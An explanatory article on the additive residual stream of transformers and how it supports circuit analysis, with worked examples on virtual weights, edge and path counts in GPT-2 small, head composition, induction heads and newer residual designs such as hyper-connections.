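# The additive residual stream of transformers and what it allows in circuit analysis

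## How a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For every position in a text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each of the network's working parts takes this vector as input, computes a new vector of the same length, and adds it to the running total. The final total determines the model's prediction of the next word.

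This layout matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations, because researchers can separate a sum into its terms. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, built a general method of analysis on this layout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still calls this additive view central.

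### From tokens to logits

The usual specimen is GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models that OpenAI published in 2019. It is far behind current systems, but researchers keep going back to it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, reported their main results on GPT-2 because it was the only model that all the earlier methods they compared could handle. It is a "decoder-only" transformer, which means that it predicts each next piece of text from the pieces before it. (The original transformer had a separate encoder, for translation.)

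A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A table assigns each token a vector, its embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Some other models handle position in the attention step instead of adding a positional vector to the stream.

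Twelve layers follow. Each one runs an attention layer first and then an MLP.

An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that and every earlier position. It divides these dot products by the square root of 64 and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix converts the 64-number average into a vector of 768 numbers that is added to the stream.

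The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on each position by itself. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The first matrix expands the stream into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. The nonlinear function σ acts on each number in that list separately, and researchers call these numbers neurons. The second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. The two $b$ vectors are constants called biases.

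After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. The formulas below omit this step, as Elhage and colleagues do.

### The running total

Take one position in the text and write $x_l$ for its residual stream on entry to layer $l$. Let $a_l$ be the vector that the attention layer outputs there and $m_l$ the vector that the MLP outputs. Then

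$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l .$$

The attention layer first computes $a_l$ from $x_l$ and the streams at earlier positions. The MLP then computes $m_l$ from $x_l + a_l$, the stream after attention has added its output.

The same equation holds for $x_l$ in terms of $x_{l-1}$, and so on down to the embedding. Substituting repeatedly gives, for a model with $L$ layers counted from zero,

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} a_l + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} m_l .$$

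The final residual stream is exactly the unweighted sum of the embedding, every attention output, and every MLP output. A part of the model that adds a vector to this sum is called a component, and the vector it adds on a given input is its term.

A toy case with a stream only two numbers wide shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding be (1, 0). A single attention head outputs (2, 1), so the stream becomes (3, 1). A final MLP takes in (3, 1) and outputs (0, 3), and the stream ends at (3, 4):

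$$(1,0) + (2,1) + (0,3) = (3,4).$$

Because components only add to the stream, none can overwrite it. A later component can remove an earlier term only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons in trained models whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, which may mean that these neurons remove what they detect.

### Splitting an attention layer into heads

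Textbook descriptions of attention do not look like a sum over heads. They stack the 64-number results of the twelve heads, $r^1$ to $r^{12}$, into one vector of 768 numbers and multiply it by a single 768-by-768 output matrix $W_O$. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the proof takes one line. Cut $W_O$ into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one block per head, and multiply block by block:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + \cdots + W_O^{12} r^{12} .$$

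A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. Splitting the output matrix by head only groups these columns by the head that supplies their weights, so each head has its own output matrix and adds its own 768-number term. Software stacks these matrices into one because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) uses the same split to measure how well individual heads do at a task.

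If the output step includes a bias, it belongs to the whole layer rather than to any one head. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) divides the bias equally among the heads, but it could equally well be kept as a separate term. The choice is a convention and doesn't change the total.

With biases left out, GPT-2 small has one embedding term, 12 × 12 = 144 head terms and 12 MLP terms, 157 in all:

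$$x_{12} = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} m_l .$$

Each position in the text has its own sum of this form, and the analyst chooses how finely to divide it. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 158 terms if the token and position embeddings are counted separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the 144 heads as its units, while *Weight Patching* (2026) treats every MLP neuron as a separate component, which would replace GPT-2 small's 12 MLP terms with 36,864 smaller ones.

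Newer models use different kinds of heads and MLPs. Barez and colleagues list gated MLPs and heads that share keys and values (both in Llama 3), and mixture-of-experts MLPs, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks (DeepSeek-V3). These designs change how a component computes its output, but the model still adds that output to the residual stream.

### What "separable" means, and what it does not

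Choose any subset $S$ of the components. Let $x_S$ be the sum of their terms and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the sum of all the others. Then

$$x = x_S + x_{\text{rest}},$$

and for any linear map $M$,

$$Mx = Mx_S + Mx_{\text{rest}} .$$

The residual stream is separable in exactly this sense. The separation holds on every input and for all $2^{157}$ subsets of GPT-2 small's components, whether or not the subset is meaningful.

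In the toy case, let $S$ contain the embedding and the MLP. Then $x_S$ = (1, 3) and $x_{\text{rest}}$ = (2, 1), which add up to (3, 4). Adding a vector's two coordinates is a linear map, so the results for the two parts, 4 and 3, add up to the result for the whole vector, 7. Taking a vector's length is not linear. The lengths of the two parts are about 3.16 and 2.24, which add up to 5.40, but the length of (3, 4) is 5.

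The linear case is useful because many of a transformer's operations on the residual stream are linear. Attention multiplies the stream by matrices to compute queries, keys and values, and the first step of an MLP is also a matrix multiplication. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the logits as a linear projection of the summed component outputs, which lets an analyst attribute a share of a prediction to each component. Normalisation complicates this, since its scaling factor depends on the whole sum.

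The final sum can be separated into a term from each component, but a component's output can still depend on the outputs of earlier ones. In the toy case, the MLP output (0, 3) in response to (3, 1), which already included the head's term. If the head had output nothing, the MLP's input would have been (1, 0), and its output might have been quite different. So (1, 3) is a correct partial sum, but there is no reason to expect the model to produce it without the head.

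Elhage and colleagues call attention heads "independent and additive", but the independence holds only between heads in the same layer, where no head takes another's output as input. A head in layer 9 depends on earlier layers because it computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that contains the outputs of all nine layers before it.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They found a few late attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out those heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The remaining components' terms changed because those components respond nonlinearly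 to what is in the stream.

For contrast, consider a model so small that this dependence disappears. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, two heads, no MLP, no normalisation and a stream of eight numbers. Its task was a symbolic version of the Mary-and-John problem, with six names and 60 possible sequences. With one head, the model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. With two heads it was always right. The first head's term pointed roughly along the sum of the directions for the correct and the incorrect name, and the second head's term roughly along their difference. Writing $c$ and $i$ for the two directions,

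$$(c + i) + (c - i) = 2c ,$$

and the wrong name cancels. Adhikari notes that the fit is loose, since the second head's term also has some component along the sum. But both heads sit in the only layer, so neither one's term depends on the other's, and the addition fully accounts for how they combine. GPT-2 small, with its twelve layers, offers no such shortcut.

### Plain networks and ResNets

In a plain layered network, each layer replaces its input. Ignoring nonlinear functions, the output is then a long product of matrices applied to the input (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*). Because each layer's matrix multiplies the result of all the earlier layers, the output contains no separate vector that one could attribute to layer 3, for example.

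Elhage and colleagues note that the idea of adding to a running total goes back to older designs, including LSTMs and highway networks. It later found wide success in the ResNet, an image-recognition network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines a block that computes $F(x) + x$, where a shortcut carries the input $x$ past the block's own computation, $F$. The original design then applied ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, to the result. This prevents the network's output from being written as a plain sum of block outputs, because applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3. Kaiming He and colleagues moved the nonlinear function off the shortcut to the start of each block's own computation, and derived the same kind of unrolled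 sum that holds for transformers.

Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote that the transformer's fully linear stream is very unusual, since even ResNets apply nonlinear functions either on the stream or whenever a block accesses it. The remark is fair, but the two cases differ. A ReLU on the stream means that the stream is no longer a sum of the blocks' outputs, whereas a ReLU at the entry to a block leaves the sum exact and only prevents that block from taking in each earlier term separately. GPT-2 is close to the second design, since Radford and colleagues moved normalisation to the input of each attention layer and MLP, a change they compared to the later ResNets. Normalisation is milder than a ReLU, though, because it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, apart from one scaling factor that depends on the input.

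Kaiming He and colleagues wanted deep networks that train well, not ones that are easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their 110-layer network had an error of 6.61% with an unaltered shortcut and 12.35% when they halved both the shortcut and the block's output. When they halved only the shortcut, the error stayed above 20%, which they counted as a failure.

### Why the stream has no preferred axes

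It is tempting to ask what the 300th number in GPT-2 small's stream stands for. The architecture gives no reason to expect an answer. Every component takes in the stream through a matrix and adds to it through a matrix, so one can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation at each point of entry. If $R$ is a rotation, multiply every embedding and every output matrix (and output bias) by $R$. The stream is now $Rx$ in place of $x$. Then replace each input matrix $W$ with $WR^{\top}$, where $R^{\top}$ is the reverse rotation. Each component receives

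$$WR^{\top}Rx = Wx ,$$

the same input as before, and the model's predictions do not change. (Normalisation needs a little care: one has to merge its per-coordinate weights into the neighbouring matrices first.)

Rotating the toy example a quarter-turn anticlockwise gives (0, 1) + (−1, 2) + (−3, 0) = (−4, 3). Every coordinate changes, but the lengths and angles stay the same, and the three vectors still add up to the total. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no "privileged basis". The neurons inside an MLP do have one, because the function σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would therefore change the result.

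This describes what the architecture can compute, but training can still favour some axes. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales its adjustments separately for each weight, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The pairs stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that set their attention scores were 56% apart. These rotations were inside the heads, so the result does not directly concern the stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) is more relevant to the stream. It traces unusually large values in transformers' hidden states to Adam-like optimisers, and shows that a variant that does Adam's averaging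 in rotated coordinates largely removes them. A coordinate that stands out in a trained model may therefore be a by-product of the optimiser.

### Circuits

The sum also lets us draw the model as a graph. Chen and colleagues' rule is to draw one arrow from $a$ and another from $b$ to any function that takes in $a + b$. The nodes are the components and the model's output. Each arrow, or edge, shows one component's term entering the input of a later component or the output. How strongly one component can affect another through an edge depends partly on their matrices, whose product gives "virtual weights".

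A circuit is a subset of these components and edges proposed as the part of the model that carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for the Mary-and-John sentences, on which GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place and did not analyse them in detail. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of those together left the model unable to do the task.

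## Why every component is connected to every earlier one

The edges of this graph follow from the sum in one step of algebra. Call anything that takes its input from the residual stream a reader. An MLP is a reader, and so is the unembedding. An attention head counts as three readers, because it computes its query, key and value separately. Each reader begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix $W$. (The formulas again leave out normalisation.) Write $t_0$ for the embedding's term and $t_1$ to $t_k$ for the terms of the components that have run since. Because the multiplication is linear, it splits by term:

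$$Wx = W(t_0 + t_1 + \cdots + t_k) = Wt_0 + Wt_1 + \cdots + Wt_k .$$

Each term in the sum on the right is one edge. Once added, a term stays in the sum, so a component in the last layer has an edge from the embedding and from every earlier head and MLP, however many layers lie between them.

Suppose the MLP in the toy case has a single neuron with input weights (2, −3), a ReLU, and output weights (0, 1). When the stream is (3, 1), the neuron receives 2·3 − 3·1 = 3, and the MLP outputs (0, 3), as before. The embedding (1, 0) contributes 2 to the neuron's input, and the head's term (2, 1) contributes 1. Without the head, the neuron would receive 2 and the MLP would output (0, 2).

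### Virtual weights

A head's term is its output matrix $W_O$ times a short list of numbers $r$, its weighted average of value vectors. The part that reaches a later reader with input matrix $W_I$ is therefore

$$W_I(W_O\,r) = (W_I W_O)\,r .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O$ the virtual weights between the two components. It acts as a weight matrix connecting them directly, although the model doesn't store it. In GPT-2 small, the product is 64 by 64 between a head and a later head's query, 3,072 by 64 between a head and a later MLP, and 3,072 by 3,072 between two MLPs. Virtual weights depend only on the trained matrices, so they stay the same for every text while $r$ changes.

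In the toy case, let the head's result $r$ be the single number 1 and its output matrix the column (2, 1). The virtual weight to the neuron is then (2, −3)·(2, 1) = 1. If the column were (3, 2), the virtual weight would be 6 − 6 = 0, and the neuron would receive nothing from the head whatever the head computed. The edge would still be on the graph, because an edge means only that the architecture allows an influence, while the weights determine how large it is. Virtual weights can easily be close to zero in a real model too. A head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can use separate subspaces and hardly interact.

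### The program passes on only the total

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers draw connections between distant layers because the residual stream is additive, while the program itself uses dynamic programming. This means that the program computes a shared intermediate result, here the running total, once and reuses it. GPT-2, for example, has no separate connection from layer 0 to layer 11 when it runs.

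A graph with arrows only between neighbouring steps would describe the same computation equally well with far fewer arrows, but each arrow would carry the whole residual stream. Connecting every component to every earlier one lets a researcher study how one head affects one later component, and change the head's contribution to that component's input alone.

In the model itself, a component that reads the residual stream multiplies the total by a matrix, so it cannot read layer 3's output separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes changing this arrangement, describes earlier outputs as still present in the sum but no longer "individually addressable". If two different sets of terms add up to the same total at every position, everything downstream therefore behaves identically. The separate edges matter only when someone intervenes on one of them.

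### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

With layers numbered from 0 to 11, there are $1 + 13l$ components before layer $l$: the embedding, plus twelve heads and an MLP for each completed layer. Each head in layer $l$ takes in terms from all of these components through each of its query, key and value inputs. The MLP runs after the heads in its layer, so it also takes in their twelve terms, for a total of $13(l+1)$. The model's output takes in terms from every component.

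| Reader | Sum | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values of heads | $3 \times 12 \times \sum_l (1 + 13l)$ | 31,320 |
| MLPs | $\sum_l 13(l+1)$ | 1,014 |
| Output | $1 + 12 \times 13$ | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups the edges differently but reaches the same total. It counts 28,512 edges from one head to another, 3,744 between a head and an MLP or the embedding, 78 among the MLPs and the embedding, and 157 into the output.

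The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. If each head has a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, the total drops to 11,611. It rises sharply if every component has a separate node at each token position. Counting this way, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports about 593,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small on one set of Mary-and-John sentences, and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B on the same set. Conmy and colleagues treat choosing the level of detail as a separate step, done before searching for a circuit. Anyone who reports that a circuit uses a small percentage of a model's edges should therefore also say how they counted the edges.

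### Edges and paths

A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. For example, one path goes from the embedding to a head in layer 2, from there to the MLP in layer 7, and from there to the output. To count the paths in GPT-2 small, go up the layers one at a time. At each attention layer, a path either goes through one of the twelve heads or skips the layer, which makes 13 options. At each MLP it has two. That gives 26 options per layer and

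$$26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

paths altogether, about $10^{17}$. This count ignores token positions and treats each head as having one input. With separate queries, keys and values there are 37 options at each attention layer and about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ paths. Nobody can test each of these in turn, whereas testing 32,491 edges is only slow.

Researchers counted paths through residual networks before they studied transformer circuits. In 2016, Veit and colleagues described image-recognition ResNets as collections of paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each path either enters or skips each block, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them (*Multi-Residual Networks*, 2016). The number of paths through exactly $k$ blocks is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$, so most paths go through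 about half the blocks. When Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained networks, performance changed smoothly with the number of paths left. They also found that the paths that contributed to the training signal were shorter than expected. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers are averaged.

That is a fair description of how gradually performance declined, but the paths are not separate models. They share blocks, and deleting one block changes the input to every later block on the remaining paths. Transformers also have a larger share of long paths. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of twelve heads in each attention layer but can skip the layer in only one way, so a path picked at random goes through about 17 of the 24 attention layers and MLPs. If short paths contribute most of the output in transformers too,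 the total of $10^{17}$ paths is a poor measure of how complicated the model's behaviour is.

A further difficulty is that the output is generally not a sum with one term per path. Take two MLPs, $f$ and $g$, one after the other. The final stream is

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big) ,$$

and the graph has four paths: through neither MLP, through $f$ alone, through $g$ alone, and through both. The first two have vectors of their own, $x$ and $f(x)$. The other two share the last term, and because $g$ is nonlinear, it does not split into $g(x)$ and $g(f(x))$. The edges into $g$ are exact, since its first matrix does distribute over the two parts. What comes out of $g$ belongs to both paths jointly.

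### Path expansion in a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying small transformers without MLPs. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, we can write the output of these models as a sum over paths.

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token with a matrix $W_E$ and immediately unembeds it with $W_U$. Its logits come from the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which.

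Now add one attention layer. Write $o_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, and $A^h_{ij}$ for the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, o_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, o_j .$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and depends only on the current token. In trained models it often captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that general grammar rules would not predict. Each head adds another path. The factors in its product, read from right to left, embed an earlier token, convert it to a value, convert that to the head's output vector, and unembed the result into logits. Elhage and colleagues call $W_O W_V$ the head's OV matrix. It determines how a token affects the prediction if the head attends to it, that is, gives it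 a large weight.

Whether the head does attend to it depends on another product. Before scaling and the softmax, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$o_i^{\top} W_E^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_E\, o_j ,$$

where $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the head's QK matrix. So two tables describe each head, one that pairs the current token with an earlier token and one that pairs the earlier token with a possible next token. Together they cover patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, possibly a gap, the current token, and the next. In a model with twelve heads, ten mainly copied, which means that they raised the logit of whatever token they attended to.

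The split into two tables also explains an odd kind of mistake. A head may attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps it predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But "keep" has the same effect on the next token in both cases, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives an account that is complete in the sense that the algorithm is no longer a mystery. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can keep all of it in mind. The paper compares this to understanding a giant linear regression.

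### Two layers

Write $H_h$ for everything head $h$ does to the streams at all positions, with its attention weights held fixed. It averages across positions and multiplies by the OV matrix, so it is linear. A two-layer model without MLPs is then a product of four factors, and multiplying out gives the paths:

$$W_U\Big(I + \sum_{h_2} H_{h_2}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h_1} H_{h_1}\Big)W_E$$

$$= W_U W_E + \sum_{h_1} W_U H_{h_1} W_E + \sum_{h_2} W_U H_{h_2} W_E + \sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} W_U H_{h_2} H_{h_1} W_E .$$

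Here $I$ leaves the stream unchanged, $h_1$ ranges over the first layer's heads, and $h_2$ ranges over the second's. With twelve heads per layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths, or 13², and this time each path has its own term.

In each of the 144 terms in the last group, one head moves information and another head then moves it again. Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For instance, two heads that both attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause.

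The expansion is exact when the attention weights are held at the values the model computed on a given text. But the weights change with the text, and the second layer's weights also depend on what the first layer added to the stream.

Adding MLPs back limits how far a model can be expanded into separate paths. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the MLP's neurons still expand into a direct path and one path per head, and $W_U$ times the MLP's second matrix still gives each neuron's effect on the logits. The only obstacle is the nonlinear function between these two steps, which can't be multiplied out. A deeper model has such a function in every layer, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

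### Four products in an attention score

Take a head in the second layer. On the query side, split the stream at the current position into the embedding $a$ and a first-layer head's term $b$. On the key side, split the stream at an earlier position into its embedding $c$ and the same first-layer head's term there, $d$. The score between the two positions, with $M$ for the QK matrix, is

$$(a+b)^{\top} M (c+d) = a^{\top}Mc + a^{\top}Md + b^{\top}Mc + b^{\top}Md .$$

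The term $a^{\top}Mc$ compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. In $a^{\top}Md$ the earlier head has changed the key, and in $b^{\top}Mc$ it has changed the query. In $b^{\top}Md$ it has changed both.

With an embedding and twelve first-layer heads on each side, the score splits into 13 × 13 = 169 products instead of four. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 terms on each side give 20,736 products. These products sum exactly to the score, but the softmax then makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions as well.

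These products are the basis for three kinds of composition between heads. In K-composition, an earlier head's term enters a later head's key, and in Q-composition it enters the query. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the term enters the value and changes what the later head moves, which is how virtual attention heads arise. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name use Q-composition. They change the queries of the heads that copy names.

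The product $b^{\top}Md$, with the earlier head on both sides, does not count as a fourth kind because it is zero whenever the K- or the Q-composition between the same two heads is zero. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* proves that its strength, normalised by the sizes of the matrices, never exceeds that of either composition. Among the 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small, it was at most 35% of the weaker of the two.

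### The induction head

The best-known example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. For example, Conmy and colleagues test the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should continue with "ley". A model with only one attention layer can learn that names tend to recur, but it cannot look up what came after the earlier "Durs", because the stream at "ley" contains no information about the token before it.

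Two layers can do it in three steps.

1. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, "Durs", and adds a term that identifies it. The stream at "ley" now contains both "this is *ley*" and "the token before was *Durs*".
2. At the second "Durs", a head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. Its key at "ley" includes the term from the first step. The QK matrix gives a high score when the current token matches the token recorded there, so the head attends to "ley".
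3. The head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

The second step is K-composition, which depends on the product $a^{\top}Md$. The keys have in effect shifted one token forward, so a query for "Durs" matches the token that followed an earlier "Durs". When there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times in a row. Statistics about which words go together are useless on such a text, yet the induction heads attended to the token after each earlier occurrence. The matching in the second step and the copying in the third both require a matrix that tends to map a token to itself. Such a matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads scored near the maximum on this measure for both steps. Elhage and colleagues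 acknowledge that eigenvalues are only a rough measure of copying, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own logits. Later work tested the induction account by patching activations.

An induction head's attention pattern is misleading on its own. It shows the head attending from "Durs" to "ley", but not that a head in the layer below made this possible.

### Removing the longer paths with frozen attention

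In the same two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues saw little V-composition, so they wanted to ignore the virtual attention heads. But the heads might still matter together even if each one was weak. A virtual head's contribution exists only in the expanded equation, so they couldn't simply set it to zero. They got round this by running the model several times on the same text.

First they ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern, then forced the heads to use these patterns in all later runs. In the second run, they also saved each head's output instead of adding it to the stream. The stream then held only the embedding, so the loss (the model's prediction error) was that of the direct path alone. Each saved output was what that head produces from the embedding alone.

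In the third run, they added those saved outputs to the stream in place of the newly computed ones. The final total was then the embedding plus each head applied to the embedding, which covers all paths through at most one head. During this run, the second-layer heads received a stream that contained the first layer's outputs, and the experimenters saved the new head outputs. Adding these in a fourth run restored the paths through two heads, which completes the output of a two-layer model. The drop in loss from each run to the next measures what the next longer group of paths adds.

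The virtual heads added little. Most of the benefit came from single heads, and chiefly from those in the second layer.

This result isn't evidence against Q- and K-composition, because the saved patterns came from the full model and already reflected the previous-token head's effect on where the induction heads attended. If the patterns had not been frozen, emptying the stream in the second run would have disrupted the attention as well, and the test could not have separated the two effects. The result also doesn't show that virtual heads are unimportant elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues speculate that these heads matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

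### A correction, and a map of the whole model

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues used a score based on virtual weights. For K-composition they multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F} .$$

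Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The original diagram showed K-composition between a single first-layer head and the induction heads, and nothing else of note.

The picture was too clean. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later reported a bug in the software behind it. To save time the program had reordered the matrices in each product. That is harmless for a trace or for eigenvalues, since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace, but the Frobenius norm can change. For instance, with

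$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

$AB$ is zero, but $BA$ is not. The reordered product happened to measure something that responds strongly to induction and filters out most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of the induction head still holds, but the claim that almost nothing else composes in this model does not hold in its original form.

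*The Communication Map of a Transformer* applies the same score to every pair of components in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, and adds a chance baseline. Randomly rotating one of the two components gives a squared score that averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. Untrained models score at this level. In trained GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs score clearly above it for K-composition and 34% clearly below. For V-composition, 25% score clearly above it and 65% clearly below, which fits what Elhage and colleagues saw in small models.

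Some of the strongest alignments span nearly the whole network. The heads in layer 0 are less aligned than chance with the heads in layers 1 to 7, yet strongly aligned with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding. This would be hard to see in a graph with arrows only between neighbouring layers. A stricter test, meant to pick out pairs that stand out even among trained ones, keeps 1,051 of the map's 28,512 head-to-head edges. The map also shows the induction wiring, with no need to run the model on any text. One previous-token head in layer 4 has the top K-composition score into every induction head.

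All of this concerns what the weights permit. A strongly aligned pair may carry almost nothing on a particular text if the earlier head outputs very little there. The paper lists this as its first limitation.

### Designs that change the graph

GPT-2's graph depends on the order in which its parts run. In the GPT-NeoX family, which includes the Pythia models, the attention layer and the MLP work in parallel from the same input:

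$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_l) .$$

The MLP no longer takes in the output of the heads in its own layer. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this removes 12 edges per layer, or 144 of the 32,491 in total, less than half a percent. The number of paths falls much more. A path can now go through one of the 12 heads, go through the MLP, or skip the layer. That leaves 14 options per layer instead of 26, and $14^{12}$ is about 1,700 times smaller than $26^{12}$. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) leaves this family of models out of its comparison of twelve models because all its measurements assume the sequential order.

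Other designs replace the plain sum. Hyper-connections, which date from 2024, keep several copies of the residual stream side by side and let the model learn how to combine them. Let $X_l$ be the $n$ streams stacked as rows, and let $F_l$ be the output of an attention layer or MLP. The update is

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + q_l\, F_l(p_l X_l) .$$

The row $p_l$ holds $n$ weights that combine the streams into one input. The column $q_l$ distributes the output over the streams, and the $n$-by-$n$ matrix $M_l$ mixes the streams with each other. All three depend partly on the token. Unrolling this as before, the input to a later layer or MLP $k$ is

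$$p_k X_k = p_k M_{k-1}\cdots M_0 X_0 + \sum_{l<k} \big(p_k M_{k-1} \cdots M_{l+1}\, q_l\big)\, F_l .$$

The bracket is a row vector times some matrices times a column vector, so it is a single number. Every component therefore still has an edge to every later one, and the input is still a sum of earlier outputs. But each output is now multiplied by a weight, which is always 1 in an ordinary stream. The virtual weights of an edge have to be multiplied by this number, which can vary from token to token.

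A long product of mixing matrices can make the signal grow out of control. *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, proposes preventing this by requiring each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. Neither such a matrix nor a product of such matrices can amplify the streams. DeepSeek uses this design in its V4 series, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

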